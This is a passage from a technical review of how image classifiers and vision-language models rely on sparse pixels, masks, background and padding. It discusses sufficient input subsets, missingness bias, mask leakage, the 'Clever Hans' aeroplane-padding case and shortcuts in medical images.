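SIS size is also an imperfect measure of improvement. Temperature scaling increased it without changing the top-scoring class for any image, so a larger SIS can simply mean that the model is less confident when most of the image is missing. For this reason, the researchers avoided comparing SIS sizes between models when they studied mistakes, but their evidence for the two remedies depends on such comparisons.

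### Newer image classifiers

Kelly and colleagues compared 15 classifiers from five families on 1,000 ImageNet images. Each pixel set only has to keep the original class as the top prediction, at any confidence. The search divides the image into four blocks, checks which combinations preserve that prediction, and subdivides the useful blocks. It repeats this from different starting divisions to rank the pixels, then adds them in that order until the classifier predicts the original class again.

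The table shows the average set size for one network from each family. EVA and ViT are transformers, and ConvNext is a modernised convolutional network.

| Network | All images | Correctly classified | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-V2 Huge (v1) | 5.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| EVA Giant | 5.4% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| ViT Large | 9.9% | 9.8% | 11.1% |
| ResNet152-D | 13.4% | 13.0% | 15.5% |
| Inception V3 | 23.9% | 23.1% | 27.1% |

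The newer and larger networks generally needed fewer pixels. Kelly and colleagues call such models "myopic" and suggest that they may be overfitting. They also suggest that the number of pixels a network needs reflects how well it handles masked images, which are unlike anything in normal use. If so, needing few pixels could be a sign of robustness, and the pixel count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

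Set sizes from different papers are hard to compare. Inception v3 needed 23.9% of the image here, but only 9.1% in the experiments of Carter and colleagues, who required 90% confidence. A set that reaches 90% confidence also keeps the class on top, so requiring only the top class should allow sets at least as small. The difference probably comes from the search methods, though the images also differed, since Carter and colleagues used only images the network classified confidently.

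The two studies also differ on misclassified images. Kelly and colleagues found that these images had larger sets, by about 2.6 percentage points of the image area after allowing for differences between models. One possible reason is that a wrong answer often has a close competitor, so the classifier needs more pixels to keep ranking it first. Carter and colleagues instead measured the number of pixels needed to reach a fixed confidence, and they used CIFAR-10. Smaller sets are therefore not a general sign that a classifier is wrong.

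Different networks again used different pixels. On a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets), Kelly and colleagues found average overlaps between 0.14 and 0.30 for the best networks of each family. The sets can also omit features that people consider important. The best networks all classified one photograph of a grey fox as a hyena, and none of their sets included the fox's distinctive black-striped tail.

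Kelly and colleagues cite earlier tests in which this search nearly always found sets inside the object or overlapping it. In Inception v3, by contrast, the sets were concentrated near the border. But a search that starts with large blocks may favour compact regions, and overlap is an easy test to pass.

Kelly and Chockler used the same search on ResNet50, MobileNet and the transformer Swin-T, and found sufficient pixel sets that averaged about 4% of the image. Sets that were also necessary and restored the original confidence took up about 53%.

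Trędowicz and colleagues fill the removed areas with blurred and distorted versions of the same photograph while searching for a mask. In a separate test, they kept the top 10% of pixels and estimated the rest from their surroundings. The average probability of the target class was still 74% for ViT-B/16 and 76% for DeiT-III, another transformer. This suggests that small sufficient sets do not arise only from filling the image with a flat colour.

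Their masks were compact and mostly lay on the object. But during the search they randomly crop, shift and rotate the partly masked picture, and require the prediction to stay the same. This easily removes border pixels, so the method may be biased against them. The masks of a small ViT and a small ConvNeXt overlapped by only about 0.13 (shared area divided by combined area). Repeated searches on the same network gave about 0.6, so chance variation in the search doesn't explain the difference between networks.

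### Training a network to select its own pixels

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a network to give both a class and a set of pixels that should be sufficient for it. During training, the network processes each image twice, the second time with the unselected pixels changed. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

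The first term penalises wrong classes, the second penalises a change of answer on the altered image, and the third penalises large sets. The constants $\lambda$ and $\xi$ set the relative weights of these terms.

On CIFAR-10, the selected sets averaged 13% of an image and preserved the answer in 90% of cases, while accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points. On ImageNet, they averaged 0.46% of an image and preserved the answer in 81% of cases, while accuracy fell by 4.7 points. The SIS procedure on ordinary networks gave smaller sets, of 0.87% on CIFAR-10 and 0.15% on ImageNet, which preserved the answer in 85% and 77% of cases.

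The 0.46% is less dramatic than it sounds, because these tests left much of the rest of the image visible. An attacker could change each unselected value by at most 0.12. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, when the researchers set the unselected pixels to zero instead, the selected sets grew from 1.4% to 23.7% of the image.

Bassan and colleagues prefer small sets of pixels because they make shorter explanations, whereas Carter and colleagues see them as a symptom of overinterpretation. Training a network to produce shorter explanations could therefore encourage the overinterpretation that Carter and colleagues want to reduce, unless something also makes the selected pixels meaningful to people.

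### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words. Researchers have mostly studied which regions of an image influence the answer, rather than which pixels are enough to produce it.

In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) made heatmaps by finding image regions whose removal lowered the probability of the answer and whose restoration raised it. When they inspected 100 examples by eye, the heatmaps for some correct answers highlighted regions that seemed irrelevant to the question, while those for some wrong answers highlighted the right region. Changing the vision part of the model had a statistically significant effect on the heatmaps, but enlarging the language part did not.

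Some answers barely depended on the image. Blurring the whole image lowered the probability of the model LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% on a quarter of the questions in a benchmark designed to test vision. Xing and colleagues excluded such questions when they compared heatmap methods.

In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) studied tokens, the internal representations that a transformer builds from square patches of an image. They corrupted an image, restored one token to its original value and measured how much of the original output came back. Across 100 examples in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the correlation between a token's influence and its overlap with the relevant object was only 0.062. Correlations were similarly low in several larger models.

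This is limited evidence that the models use the background. Kumar S and colleagues measure overlap as the area shared by the patch and the object's bounding box, divided by the total area the two cover. A patch entirely inside a box twenty times its size scores 0.05. One of their main examples, a highly influential token with an overlap of 0.049, could therefore be entirely on the object. Other influential tokens had no overlap, but transformers mix information between patches, so a token outside the object may still carry information about it.

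## Whether masked images show what a model uses

Carter and colleagues inferred what a network uses from its answers to photographs with 90% or 95% of the pixels masked. They did not observe it using a few pixels of an ordinary photograph. Other researchers have found several ways this kind of inference goes wrong, and the supplement to the overinterpretation paper contains evidence of some of them.

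### How the search affects the border pattern

Carter and colleagues suspected that ties in backward selection produced ResNet20's cluster of pixels along the bottom edge of CIFAR-10 images. A tie occurs when masking any of several pixels would leave the same confidence, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. A fixed rule favours the same positions in every image. Ties are likely when the network is almost certain, because computers store probabilities with limited precision and masking any of many pixels then gives exactly the same number.

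To test this explanation, Carter and colleagues added random noise with a variance of $10^{-12}$ to the network's outputs to break ties between pixels at random. They ran the search three times on each of 1,000 test images. The retained pixels moved towards the centre, so the cluster at the bottom came from the tie-breaking rule.

For this comparison, the researchers set the gradient search to remove one pixel at a time, so its bias toward edge pixels on CIFAR-10 doesn't come from removing pixels in blocks.

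They reply that they check every set by running the model on it, which makes the maps "accurate depictions of what is sufficient". This is true of each set, but a search that favours edges will never return a second sufficient set on the object.

The ImageNet border map for Inception v3 came from the gradient search alone. An exhaustive search would need about four billion runs of the network per image, so the comparison that revealed the difference on CIFAR-10 isn't practical on ImageNet. The map shows that the network can reach 90% confidence on sets of pixels, many of them near the edges. It doesn't show that the border matters more to the network than the centre, or how much of the pattern comes from the search.

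### How networks react to masked images

Masking is meant to remove information without adding any, but Jain, Salman and colleagues showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) that the mask itself often changes a model's prediction. When they blacked out half of each ImageNet photograph in random 16×16 patches, a ResNet50 assigned many of the images to a few classes unrelated to their content, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A grid of black squares looks like a crossword puzzle, so the network seemed to be classifying the mask.

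The network's predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least salient patches first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones.

Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias. They also found it in Inception v3, VGG16 and an adversarially trained ResNet50, and on CIFAR-10 as well as ImageNet. It also appeared when they used the dataset average as the filler, as Carter and colleagues did. But Jain and colleagues masked patches or irregular connected regions, not scattered single pixels.

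The bias can also change which regions appear to matter. LIME, a popular explanation method, scores regions by hiding them in many combinations. Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet50 with eight filler colours for the hidden regions. The regions it ranked highest overlapped between colours only slightly more than randomly chosen regions would.

The model's confidence on a sufficient input subset depends on the filler as well as the retained pixels. A single bright pixel surrounded by flat grey creates a sharp contrast that wasn't in the photograph, and the network's filters respond to it. Scattered pixels may therefore be sufficient only with the grey around them. Pixels on the object may also fall short of the confidence threshold because the filler adds evidence for another class.

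Masked images are so unlike a pretrained network's training images that it can fail on them even when the remaining pixels contain enough information to classify them. When Carter and colleagues kept a random 10% of the pixels in each ImageNet image, the pretrained Inception v3 classified only 0.75% of the images correctly. A new Inception v3 trained on such images reached 64.5%.

One reply to this objection is that missingness bias produces wrong predictions, whereas the selected subsets preserve the original ones. A general drift towards a few classes couldn't produce the right prediction on 94.8% of CIFAR-10 images. But the search selects masked images for which the network's prediction stays the same, so it will tend to find cases where the filler does no harm or even helps.

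Another answer is to retrain the network on masked images, which makes them normal input. Jain and colleagues found that training a ResNet50 with half the patches removed largely eliminated its bias. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), describes the resulting dilemma, which is that retraining changes the model under study, while masking pixels changes the kind of input it receives.

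Vision transformers can process any number of tokens, so a researcher can remove part of an image without filler by deleting the tokens for those patches. When Jain and colleagues removed large parts of images this way, a small transformer still gave its original answers. Some of its advantage over the ResNet50 came from the architecture, since the transformer also did better when they blacked out the patches instead. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also deletes tokens to avoid using filler.

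Token deletion can't test Carter and colleagues' pixel subsets, because each token covers 256 pixels. Jain and colleagues delete a token if any of its pixels is masked, so an image with 90% of its pixels masked at random would have practically no tokens left. The method could test whether the outermost ring of patches, 52 of the 196 in a 224×224 image, is enough for a confident prediction.

A newer method leaves the network as it is and corrects its output. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a transformer that changed its answer on a brain scan from "tumour" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions, although the tumour was still visible. Their method, MCal, takes the vector of class scores $z$ and replaces it with

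$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The correction uses a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$, chosen so that the corrected answer on a masked input matches the network's answer on the original input. This correction often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did.

All their tests used medical data. They warn that the correction can overfit when there are many classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, $W$ and $b$ would together have about a million entries. The correction could also make more sets of pixels pass the sufficiency threshold, because it learns to recover the original answer from a masked image. Those sets would be sufficient for the corrected model, but not necessarily for the original.

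### Class information in the mask

Another weakness of retraining is that the positions of the retained pixels can carry information about the class, whatever the pixels' values. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed this problem, called mask leakage, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

Their analysis uses mutual information. $I(A;B)$ is the amount, in bits, by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked image, including its filler. The total information that $M$ and $x'$ together provide about $C$ is the same in whichever order one learns them. Learning the mask first gives $I(C;M) + I(C;x'|M)$, where the bar means "when $M$ is already known". Learning the image first gives $I(x';C) + I(C;M|x')$. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

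$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'|M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M|x')$$

The left side is the information available to a network trained on masked images, and it limits the accuracy the network can reach. On the right, $I(C;x'|M)$ is the information in the pixel values, which the experimenter wants to measure, and $I(C;M)$ is the information in the mask. The subtracted term, $I(C;M|x')$, is the information the mask would add if the masked image were already known.

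If the filler is a constant that stands out, anyone can work out the mask from the masked image. The mask then adds no new information, so the subtracted term is zero and all the information in the mask counts towards the result.

In an example from Rong and colleagues, a classifier must say whether an object is in the left or right half of a picture. An explanation method correctly identifies the object's pixels, and the experimenter removes them. A retrained classifier can still get every answer right, because the hole shows where the object was. If both classes are equally common, the mask carries one bit about the class, which is enough to determine it, so the remaining pixel values need not contribute anything.

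On real images, the shape of a mask can reveal the class. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on black-and-white masks of CIFAR-10 images, without the images' pixel values. The masks came from eight attribution methods, and those from the most informative method gave almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on full images. They also trained a small network to identify the filler pixels in masked images, and it made almost no mistakes when the filler was the dataset average.

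Carter and colleagues used the same kind of filler. There are more than $10^{86}$ ways to keep 51 of 1,024 pixels, so a mask can encode about 288 bits, while naming one of ten classes takes only 3.3 bits. The masks could therefore leak the class, but the 80% figure may not apply here because backward selection produces different masks from attribution methods. The published tables don't include results for a network trained on the masks alone, which would measure the leakage directly.

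Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give an extreme case in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They trained two networks together, one to select pixels and the other to classify the image from those pixels. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the pair reached 96% accuracy with one selected pixel per image. One pixel can't show which digit was written, so the first network had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. The paper also proves that, when the image determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes, such a pair does best by selecting at most one pixel.

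Backward selection doesn't train a second network alongside the first, so no training process rewards it for developing a code. It can still favour pixels that reveal the network's prediction. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, distinguish methods that select features using the true label from those that use the predicted one. Using the true label can make the selected features look more informative than the complete input. This can't happen on average with the predicted label, but for particular inputs the predicted class can look more likely than it is.

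One example is a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". Leaving out "denies" could raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%, even though every remaining word comes from the original note.

Carter and colleagues select pixels using the predicted class to avoid adding information about the true class of misclassified images. This rules out the worst kind of leakage, but their search still begins by masking the pixels whose removal leaves the predicted class most likely, including pixels that count against that class. As this would suggest, the networks' confidence was higher on the 5% subsets than on full images for all three CIFAR-10 architectures, by 3.5 percentage points for ResNet20 and 1.2 for VGG16.

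### Accuracy follows the network that chose the pixels

Carter and colleagues also trained networks on pixels that a different architecture had selected. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images reduced to 5% of their pixels. In each row, the same network selected the pixels for both training and testing.

| Network that selected the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
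|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| None (full images) | – | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |

A ResNet20 trained on full images reaches 92.5% accuracy. When it is trained on images with 95% of the pixels removed, it reaches 94.9% if ResNet18 selected the remaining pixels. ResNet18's accuracy drops from 95.2% to 92.5% when it is trained on the pixels ResNet20 selected. Accuracy depends much more on which network selected the pixels than on which architecture learns from them.

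The effect is larger on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, where ResNet20 scores 69.4% on full images but 75.1% on the subsets selected by ResNet18, the same as ResNet18's score on full images.

According to Carter and colleagues, these results show that the subsets contain valid signals that don't depend on the model. Leakage of ResNet18's predictions would also explain them. The search runs ResNet18 on each whole test image and selects pixels that preserve its prediction. The new ResNet20 may have learned to recover that prediction from the choice of pixels, which would let it match ResNet18's accuracy. This is an inference from the published accuracies, not a finding of the paper. A more direct test would be to check whether ResNet20 repeats ResNet18's mistakes on the same images.

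The masked image is computed from the full image, so it can't contain more information about the class. ResNet20 can still classify masked images more accurately than full ones because ResNet18, which extracts more information from the full image, passes some of it on through its choice of which pixels to keep.

The selecting network's prediction could reach the new network through the pixel values as well as the mask. If the search tends to keep blue pixels when the prediction is "aeroplane" and brown ones when it is "horse", the colours reveal the prediction regardless of where the pixels are. The accuracies don't distinguish between these two routes. One condition for overinterpretation is that the subsets generalise, and both routes weaken the argument that they do, because a new network can classify the test subsets correctly by recovering the prediction another network made from the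 full image.

Training with random shifts and mirror images should blur a simple code based on exact positions, but it lowered accuracy on the subsets by only 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which counts against such a code. But the networks trained this way scored only 11% to 14% on full images, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while networks trained on random subsets with the same shifts and mirror images scored 21% to 37%. So what the networks learned from selected pixels was less useful on full images than what others learned from random pixels. Without the shifts and mirror images, the comparison was mixed, and VGG16 did better after training on selected pixels.

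### How much random pixels reveal

A random mask doesn't depend on the image, so it carries no information about the class, and anything a network learns from the retained pixels must come from their values. Carter and colleagues included random subsets of pixels as a baseline. The table shows the results for ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The networks in the second and third rows were trained and tested on the same kind of subset.

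| Pixels | Inception v3, top-1 | Inception v3, top-5 | ResNet50, top-1 | ResNet50, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 77.2% | 93.5% | 76.1% | 92.9% |
| Selected 10% | 71.4% | 83.7% | 65.7% | 80.5% |
| Random 10% | 64.5% | 85.4% | 55.7% | 79.1% |

For Inception v3, the selected pixels gave only 7 percentage points more top-1 accuracy than random ones and slightly less top-5 accuracy, possibly because the search keeps evidence for the predicted class and discards evidence for the alternatives. This would improve a new network's top prediction but not its next four.

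The random result is less surprising than it looks. A tenth of a 299×299 image is about 8,900 pixels, as many as in a thumbnail of roughly 95×95, and most people can recognise an object in a thumbnail that size. Neighbouring pixels are also usually similar (Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10), so even a random scatter preserves much of the picture's layout and colour.

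Masked images can look like nonsense partly because the filler separates the retained pixels and hides their structure. A network that can classify an image with 90% of it missing isn't necessarily using a meaningless signal. Carter and colleagues tested people only on CIFAR-10, and they called the ImageNet subsets nonsensical based on how the examples look.

The case is stronger on CIFAR-10, where 5% of the image is 51 pixels, about as many as in a 7×7 thumbnail. Networks trained on random subsets of that size reached only 50% to 54% accuracy, while those trained on selected pixels reached 92% to 95%. Sparsity can't explain this gap of about 40 points, though leakage might explain some of it.

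The baseline also doesn't explain how the original networks behave. The pretrained Inception v3 almost always fails when given a random 10% of the pixels but does well on the selected 10%. It responds to something specific in those pixels or their arrangement, but the accuracies don't show what it is.

### Separating pixel values from the choice of pixels

Rong and colleagues reduce mask leakage by making the filler hard to recognise. Their method, ROAD, replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise the filler by its smoothness.

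This filler made it much harder for the researchers' small network to tell original pixels from replacements. It also made retraining largely unnecessary for comparing attribution methods. When the researchers removed the most important pixels first, the filler raised agreement between the rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

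This filler would also help in studying overinterpretation because it uses only the retained pixels, so it adds nothing from the masked part of the photograph. It produces a blurred picture that people might recognise more easily than coloured dots on grey. The participants' 19.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 subsets could therefore rise, and fewer of the subsets would then count as meaningless.

Another approach keeps the plain filler but trains the evaluating network on random masks. Because these masks are unrelated to the class, the network doesn't learn to infer the class from the mask. Jethani and colleagues (2021) train an evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with a random half of the features masked, then test it on the selected pixels. Carter and colleagues trained networks on random 5% subsets, which is most of what this test needs, but their tables don't include those networks' accuracy on the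 selected subsets.

EVAL-X doesn't catch every kind of leakage. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to score well on it for text while ignoring how the model reached its prediction. The method selects words by how strongly they are associated with the predicted label, so the selected words reveal the label. Blue pixels selected for "aeroplane" could reveal the label in the same way.

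Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define the problem generally in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. A selection encodes the label if knowing which features were selected still helps to predict the label once the values of those features are known. The hole in the example of the object on the left or right would meet this definition.

None of these tests shows whether the original network relies on a region in ordinary photographs. Yang and colleagues train a network to respond to a small planted pattern, called a trigger, so that they know which pixels it relies on. They then check whether an explanation method identifies those pixels. To measure this, they replace the pixels the method identifies with those from the clean version of the same image, which avoids artificial filler. Their benchmark evaluates explanation methods, not existing classifiers, but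 a similar experiment could test the ImageNet border map. If the gradient search still returned mostly edge pixels for a network with a trigger in the centre, its maps would be poor evidence that Inception v3 relies on the border.

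## When padding added in preprocessing carries information about the class

Software computes padding from the photograph, so the padding can't contain any information about the class that wasn't already in the photograph or its dimensions. But it can make that information easier for a network to use. How much the padding reveals depends on what fills it and whether its size varies between images.

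If preprocessing adds the same black band to every image, whether of a horse or an aeroplane, the band carries no information about the class.

If the fill is constant but the size of the band varies, the band reveals the shape of the original photograph and nothing else. With $B$ for the band, $s$ for the shape and $C$ for the class, the mutual information satisfies

$$I(C;B) \le I(C;s)$$

The band is then informative only if photographs of different classes tend to have different shapes.

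Padding made by copying or mirroring the image's edges also contains part of the photograph. Copying can turn a thin strip of clear sky into a wide, smooth band.

### Predicting the class from the shape

Suppose a dataset contains 500 photographs of aeroplanes and 500 of people, with these shapes:

| | Landscape | Portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 400 | 100 |
| Person | 200 | 300 |

A classifier that labels every landscape-format photograph "aeroplane" and every portrait-format one "person" gets 700 out of 1,000 right, compared with 500 from guessing. The photograph's shape provides about 0.12 of the 1 bit of information needed to determine the class. A network trained on black-padded versions could reach 70% accuracy from the position of the bands, without using any of the photograph's pixels.

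An association like this doesn't always improve accuracy. With 900 aeroplanes and 100 people, and the same share of landscape photographs in each class as before, aeroplanes make up 95% of the landscape photographs and 75% of the portrait ones. The best guess is "aeroplane" either way, so the shape changes only how confident the network should be.

Some medical datasets have a much stronger link between image shape and class. In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) trained a classifier on only the width, height, megapixel count and aspect ratio of mammograms. They measured its AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

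In a local copy of KAU-BCMD, a dataset from King Abdulaziz University, a classifier separated suspicious mammograms from normal ones with an AUC of 1.0. No suspicious image had the same dimensions as any normal one. Most of the normal images were 2816×3584 pixels, while nearly all those in the larger of the two suspicious categories were 467×578. Both groups showed whole breasts, so Toufah and colleagues suspect that someone exported or cropped them differently.

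The images were not padded, but padding them to fit a 224×224 square would add 48 columns to the 2816×3584 images and 43 to the 467×578 ones. That difference of two or three pixels on each side would separate most normal images from most suspicious ones.

In the Chinese dataset CMMD, by contrast, all images have the same dimensions, and the classifier's AUC was exactly 0.5. On CBIS-DDSM, a set of digitised films, the AUC averaged only 0.65 over repeated splits of the data and was below 0.6 on the official splits for its two types of lesion.

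Removing the padding doesn't necessarily remove the leak. When Toufah and colleagues resized every KAU-BCMD image to 224×224, four simple measures of sharpness and contrast still separated the classes with an AUC of about 0.86 in the local copy and 0.85 in a public one. The 2021 paper *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* describes a similar risk in a collection of chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19, where one source supplied images of 1024×1024 pixels and another 299×299. Neither would need padding, but models usually resize them to a size in between, which shrinks one group and enlarges the other.

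Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, distinguish two requirements for a shortcut. An attribute has utility if it is associated with the label, and detectability if a network can infer it from the image. In the skin-lesion dataset ISIC 2019, an image's original height and width scored higher on both than the patient's age or sex. Even after the researchers resized and cropped all the images to the same dimensions, detectability was 0.89 for original image height, compared with 0.11 for age. The researchers suggest that the original size indicates which camera or clinic produced the image.

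These audits show that a network could use image size, but testing whether a particular network does requires an experiment on that trained network.

### The aeroplane network

The best-documented case of a network using input padding comes from Lapuschkin and colleagues. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained convolutional network on PASCAL VOC 2012 images, which they padded by copying edge pixels. The network performed well on the VOC 2007 test photographs, with an average precision of 88% for aeroplanes.

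The researchers had already examined heatmaps for all twenty classes by eye without noticing anything wrong at the borders. They found the problem with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps of many images to find the different ways a model reaches the same answer. It works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for each image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size, here 20×20.
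3. Link each heatmap to the few others most similar to it.
4. Use the links to estimate how many separate groups there are.
5. Inspect the heatmaps and photographs in each group.

The fourth step uses a matrix $W$, in which $w_{ij}$ is 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix that gives the number of links for each heatmap, and let $L = D - W$. For any set of numbers $v_i$, one for each heatmap,

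$$v^\top L v = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2$$

This sum is zero only if linked heatmaps have the same number. Heatmaps in unconnected groups can have different numbers, so $L$ has one zero eigenvalue for each group. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which makes some of these eigenvalues slightly larger than zero. The number of small eigenvalues before a large jump, called an eigengap, suggests how many groups there are. The researchers used a normalised version of $L$ to compare classes with different numbers of images.

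For aeroplanes, the eigenvalues had several large gaps, which suggested that the network had distinct ways of recognising them. One small group consisted of aeroplanes against blue sky, with heatmaps strongest along the top and bottom borders. The photographs also formed a cluster of aeroplanes in flight, so grouping them without the heatmaps would have revealed the blue skies but not the network's response to the padding.

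*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) later extended SpRAy to much larger datasets, including ImageNet. SpRAy can find a suspicious pattern without anyone knowing in advance what to look for, but a person still has to interpret the groups and test the explanation.

### Replacing the padding

Lapuschkin and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to associate smooth borders with aeroplanes. To test this, they prepared the test photographs in six ways and compared the network's scores for "aeroplane". The baseline was the copied-edge padding used in training. The table shows how the score changed with the other five.

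| How the image became square | Aeroplane photographs | Other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored edges | Lower | Lower |
| Central crop, without padding | Lower | Lower |
| Sky-blue padding | Lower, but by less than with cropping | Higher |
| Padding in one random colour | Lower, by much more than with sky blue | Higher in the published examples of uniform padding |
| Random noise | Lower, by the largest amount | Lower |

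The results for aeroplane photographs alone would be ambiguous. The network was trained on PASCAL VOC images padded only with copied edges, so any other padding might have lowered its score by being unfamiliar. Cropping also changes more than the border, because it enlarges the object and removes part of the scene.

The comparison between fills is more informative. Random noise and a random flat colour are both unfamiliar, but the flat colour lowered the score less, as expected if the network responds to smoothness. Sky-blue padding also raised the aeroplane score of photographs without an aeroplane, which unfamiliarity alone wouldn't explain.

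The researchers then divided the photographs without aeroplanes into about 3,800 landscape ones, which need padding at the top and bottom, and 900 portrait ones, which need it at the sides. Constant-colour padding raised the aeroplane score more for the landscape photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because a camera pointed at the sky usually leaves out things near the ground, so the top and bottom of the picture are often empty.

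The landscape and portrait photographs also differ in content, so the position of the padding may not explain the whole difference. Adding bands of the same width to the top and bottom of a square photograph, and then to its sides instead, would change the position of the padding while keeping the content the same.

The padding was only part of the evidence the network used. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the average relevance of pixels outside and inside the object, counting only pixels that supported the answer. For aeroplanes, the network depended only weakly on the surroundings. Replacing the padding with noise hardly changed the heatmap in the middle of the picture. They conclude that the border effect was consistent, but that the network "does not dominantly depend on it".

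They also warn that the network might produce many false alarms if someone pointed a camera at an empty sky. They did not test this, and their published averages measure changes in score, not how many photographs would change class.

### Why replacing the padding is stronger evidence than a heatmap

Replacing the padding while leaving the photograph unchanged directly measures how the network responds to a different border. Any change in the score must come from the new padding or its contrast with the photograph. A heatmap can suggest that the border matters, but it doesn't measure this response.

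In this experiment, a classifier's response to flat, sky-like bands is evidence of reliance as well as sensitivity, because the software produces such bands when it pads aeroplane photographs by copying their edges. A response to random noise would show only sensitivity, because this preprocessing never produces noisy bands.

Heatmaps can also mislead. Anders and colleagues cite research showing that someone can alter a model to produce almost any heatmap without changing its predictions. Even an unaltered model may produce a plausible heatmap for a wrong answer. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured how strongly heatmaps were concentrated on the chest for 303,768 decisions by each of two networks at three sites. Adding this measure to the networks' own confidence never improved the AUC for detecting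 errors by more than 0.011. For one network, heatmaps for wrong positive findings were slightly more concentrated on the chest than those for correct ones at the training hospital, but less concentrated in Vietnam.

Editing an image can also give misleading results, because it changes more than the feature under study. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) address this with a matched control in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. They erase a lesion by filling it in from its surroundings, then use the same tool to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere in the original image. Both edits should change the model's answer equally often if it reacts only to traces of editing, but erasing the lesion should change it more often if the model uses the lesion.

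Nine commercial models answered "absent" or referred the case 27 to 47 percentage points more often after the lesion was erased than after the control edit, so they used the lesion to some extent. They still reported it on 41% to 62% of the images from which it had been erased. They never reported it on a blank image, so the question alone didn't produce these answers. Some erasures may have left traces of the lesion, but the models also reported it on 43% of a small set of images in which specialists had accepted the erasure.

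### Medical images without the organ

In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) trained early COVID-19 classifiers on chest X-rays with the centre blacked out, which removed most of the lungs. These classifiers performed about as well as those trained on whole images. Maguolo and Nanni conclude that the networks were learning patterns in the datasets that had nothing to do with COVID-19.

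In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network on each of five versions of 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish dataset PadChest: complete, without the lungs, without a rectangle containing the lungs, with only the lungs, and with only that rectangle. Removing the whole rectangle also hides the outline of the lungs, which would otherwise remain visible as the edge of the mask.

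With the whole rectangle removed in both training and testing, the AUC was still at least 0.74 for all five conditions, so the rest of the image contains considerable information about the diagnosis. Some of this information may come from signs of the patient's age or sex, since a simple model that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.77, depending on the condition.

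Networks trained on complete images also did better when the lungs were missing than when only the lungs were visible. This is weaker evidence that they normally ignore the lungs, because masking produces unfamiliar images and the two masks remove different amounts of the image. The area around the lungs can also contain real signs of disease. An enlarged heart remains visible if the mask covers only the lungs, and fluid around the lungs may extend beyond the mask.

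To check for such signs, the researchers asked a radiology resident to interpret a sample of the masked images. The resident found only 2 of the 35 conditions present in images without the lungs, one of which was an enlarged heart. Human recognition is an imperfect test here too, because the resident found even complete images difficult without knowing the direction of the X-ray.

Heatmaps for the images without lungs highlighted areas near the edges for no apparent reason. Sourget and colleagues had added black padding where necessary to preserve the images' proportions, so the width of the padding could have been one of the cues. Their experiments don't separate the effect of padding from the effects of body parts outside the lungs, text or scanner noise. Adding the images' original dimensions to the simple model would show how much shape alone could predict.

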